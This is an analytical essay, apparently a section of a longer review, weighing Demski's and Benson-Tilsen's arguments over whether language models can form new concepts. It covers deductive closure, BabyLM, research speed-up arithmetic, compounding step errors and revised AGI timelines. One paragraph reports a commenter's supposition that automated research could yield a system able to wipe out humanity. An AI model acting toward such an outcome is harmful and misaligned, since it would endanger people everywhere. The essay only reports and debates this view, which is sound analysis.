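- Training on human ratings, which ChatGPT introduced to the public in 2022, can take it as far as people's ability to tell good answers from bad ones.
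- Training on problems with checkable answers, which produced the reasoning models of 2024, can take it as far as the available tests can measure.

Models' mathematical results from 2026 fit this account well, since proofs are among the easiest things to check. They also make some of Demski's concessions out of date, because models have now proved theorems that nobody had proved before. The results are weaker evidence about subjects where nobody can grade an answer quickly.

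Demski went on to ask how much a model could reach from knowledge that people already have. The *deductive closure* of human knowledge is everything that follows from it logically. The *inductive closure* also includes whatever generalisations the facts support, and everything that follows from those. If K is present knowledge, D adds the deductions and I adds the generalisations, the process runs

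K → D(K) → I(D(K)) → D(I(D(K))) → …

He thought that current models fell well short of even D(K), but that a system close to it would answer questions better than human experts and might already be dangerous.

The deductive closure of the usual axioms of mathematics contains every theorem that anyone will ever prove from them, so the hard part is choosing which of its infinitely many statements to derive. Adding a definition to a theory can make a proof short enough to find, even though it never makes a new statement provable in the old vocabulary, since anyone can replace the defined word with its definition. A system with limited time would therefore need good concepts to get far into the closure, and Demski's argument doesn't remove the need for concept formation. He seems to accept this, since he expected that models trained to prove harder theorems would at some point have to invent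 abstractions in their written reasoning.

Demski and Benson-Tilsen disagreed about whether this had begun. Demski took *Connecting the Dots* as a sign that models were already slightly creative. Benson-Tilsen replied that the experiment only showed a model attaching a label to an idea it already had. The later finding that adding one vector can produce most of the effect supports Benson-Tilsen in the case of the cities. Demski worried that critics could always redefine creativity as whatever models had not yet achieved.

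Benson-Tilsen and Demski also interpreted the results of the BabyLM Challenge differently. In this competition, researchers train a language model on about as much text as a person encounters. The entries reached roughly the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Benson-Tilsen took this as confirmation that models trained on human amounts of data are much worse. Demski considered it a good result for a small budget, and he had once thought that the design of transformers would prevent them from getting even that far. The result is evidence against a fixed limit on learning from little data, but it does not show that anyone could train a current frontier model on so little text.

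At an earlier live debate, an audience member objected that Demski was addressing only one shortcoming at a time, and that the next might be one nobody had thought of. Demski replied that researchers trying to make AI more capable can work this way because they can try again after each failure. Benson-Tilsen objected to this approach on the grounds that fixing one task after another produces a system that does more tasks, but might never produce one that has ideas.

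He suspects that training gives models the wrong kind of feedback. Evolution selected brains by how well they worked over a whole life, including years of thought with no immediate result, whereas training mostly rewards short tasks with clear answers. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* similarly notes that companies pay experts to write worked examples for particular skills, and infers that models which need this still lack "the critical core of learning". The inference is plausible but incomplete, since people also spend many years on worked examples at school.

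### Whether AI research needs the missing ability

In another reply, Demski grants that models may not be creative, but argues that human researchers could find the missing ingredient sooner if models can take over enough of the work of AI research. He thinks the field has far more ideas than time to build them. A professor's plan for a new kind of AI system might occupy graduate students for thirty years, and models that made programming almost effortless could reduce this to weeks. Systems that combined all the published ideas into one program might improve very quickly, with people still supplying the originality.

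Benson-Tilsen agreed that this would help but doubted that it would more than double the speed of the relevant research. The ideas he has in mind take long immersion in a problem, and most researchers never have such an idea. Extra hours don't produce proportionately more of these ideas.

A standard formula shows what the two are disagreeing about. If a share p of the work goes k times as fast and the rest stays the same, the overall speed-up is

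1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/k).

If programming takes half of the time needed for a breakthrough, even infinitely fast programming only doubles the pace. A tenfold speed-up requires models to take over at least 90% of the work. A commenter in *METR's 14h 50% horizon impacts the economy* expects AI to make the search for new approaches 1.5 to 2 times as fast. By the same arithmetic, models would have to take over a third to a half of the work, or somewhat more if they are not infinitely fast. Nobody has measured this share for conceptual breakthroughs. It may also change, because researchers who can test an idea in an afternoon will probably come up with better ideas.

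The work that models do well matches this division. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 models will have a 50% chance of completing some software projects that would take a person years or decades, provided the projects are easy to check and need little original thought. If the model has to succeed 90% of the time, the predicted project length drops to hours or days.

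Some sceptics accept that AI could transform the world without being generally intelligent. A commenter quoted in *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* insists that models are not running the algorithms of a general intelligence, but thinks they might automate research and lead to a system that could wipe out humanity and still not be an AGI. On this view, AI could be dangerous even if the argument about missing abilities is correct.

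### Gaps of degree

Another objection is that models already have both abilities to a small extent, so they only need to improve. Demski treats creativity as several abilities that vary continuously, and cites a modest success on this scale. Wyeth had claimed that models had produced "precisely zero" insights, but accepted one of his readers' counterexamples as a real if unexciting innovation. Benson-Tilsen also grants that a trained model has a tiny amount of flexible intelligence. The commenter who feared an extinction without AGI denies that there is a sliding scale between the two.

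Whether small successes accumulate matters more than whether the difference is one of degree. Suppose a new theory takes 20 conceptual steps, each of which depends on the one before. A thinker who gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the theory in about 12% of attempts. If that figure drops to 50%, the thinker will succeed about once in a million attempts and would appear to lack the ability altogether.

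If the thinker can check each step before going on, a step with even odds of success takes two tries on average, and the whole theory takes about 40. A weak ability to form concepts could therefore achieve a lot in mathematics, where checks are quick, but in biology, where they are slow, the same weakness could be as serious as lacking the ability entirely.

The same holds for out-of-context reasoning. A model that connects facts unreliably may do well enough when it can check each connection in writing, but not when a conclusion depends on a dozen connections in a row and it can't write any of them down.

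### How the positions have changed

Demski began the 2025 debate thinking there was a 50–60% chance that AI far beyond human ability would arrive by about 2030, and ended it at roughly 30%. He reasoned that spending on computing power could not keep growing so fast beyond that date, and that the field had produced a major change in training only about once every two years. Fast progress would therefore have to come from one or two more such changes, or from larger models alone. Benson-Tilsen put the chance at about 1% or less. He had changed Demski's mind considerably, but not on whether models were slightly creative.

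Others have since moved in the opposite direction. Demski had relied partly on *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast in which automated programming speeds up AI research. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote that forecast, brought forward his median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, many experts who had become more sceptical in 2025 were predicting an imminent explosion in AI capabilities by early 2026. These forecasts are mostly about programming and research speed, so a person could accept them and still agree with Benson-Tilsen about concepts.

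He has changed his mind very little. When a reader asked whether AI solutions to open problems posed by Erdős had affected his view, he said that they hadn't affected it much and were hard to evaluate. He explained that proving something new is a much broader category than thinking of a concept that mathematicians find interesting. The reader didn't mention the unit distance conjecture or the Riemann hypothesis, so the answer doesn't show what he thinks of those results. Demski's estimate, Sotala's list of failures and Sotala's retreat from part of his argument all date from 2025, before any of the major proofs.

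Benson-Tilsen said in the debate that he expected language models not to do certain things in the next few years, including matching the models of the time after training on 300 times less data, and coming up, unaided, with many mathematical concepts as interesting to mathematicians as those that people produce. He has since acknowledged that models may form a few concepts in a limited way. The chain of theta lifts in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis could turn out to be one such concept, but Alpöge guided that work, and Benson-Tilsen's prediction was about many concepts produced without help.
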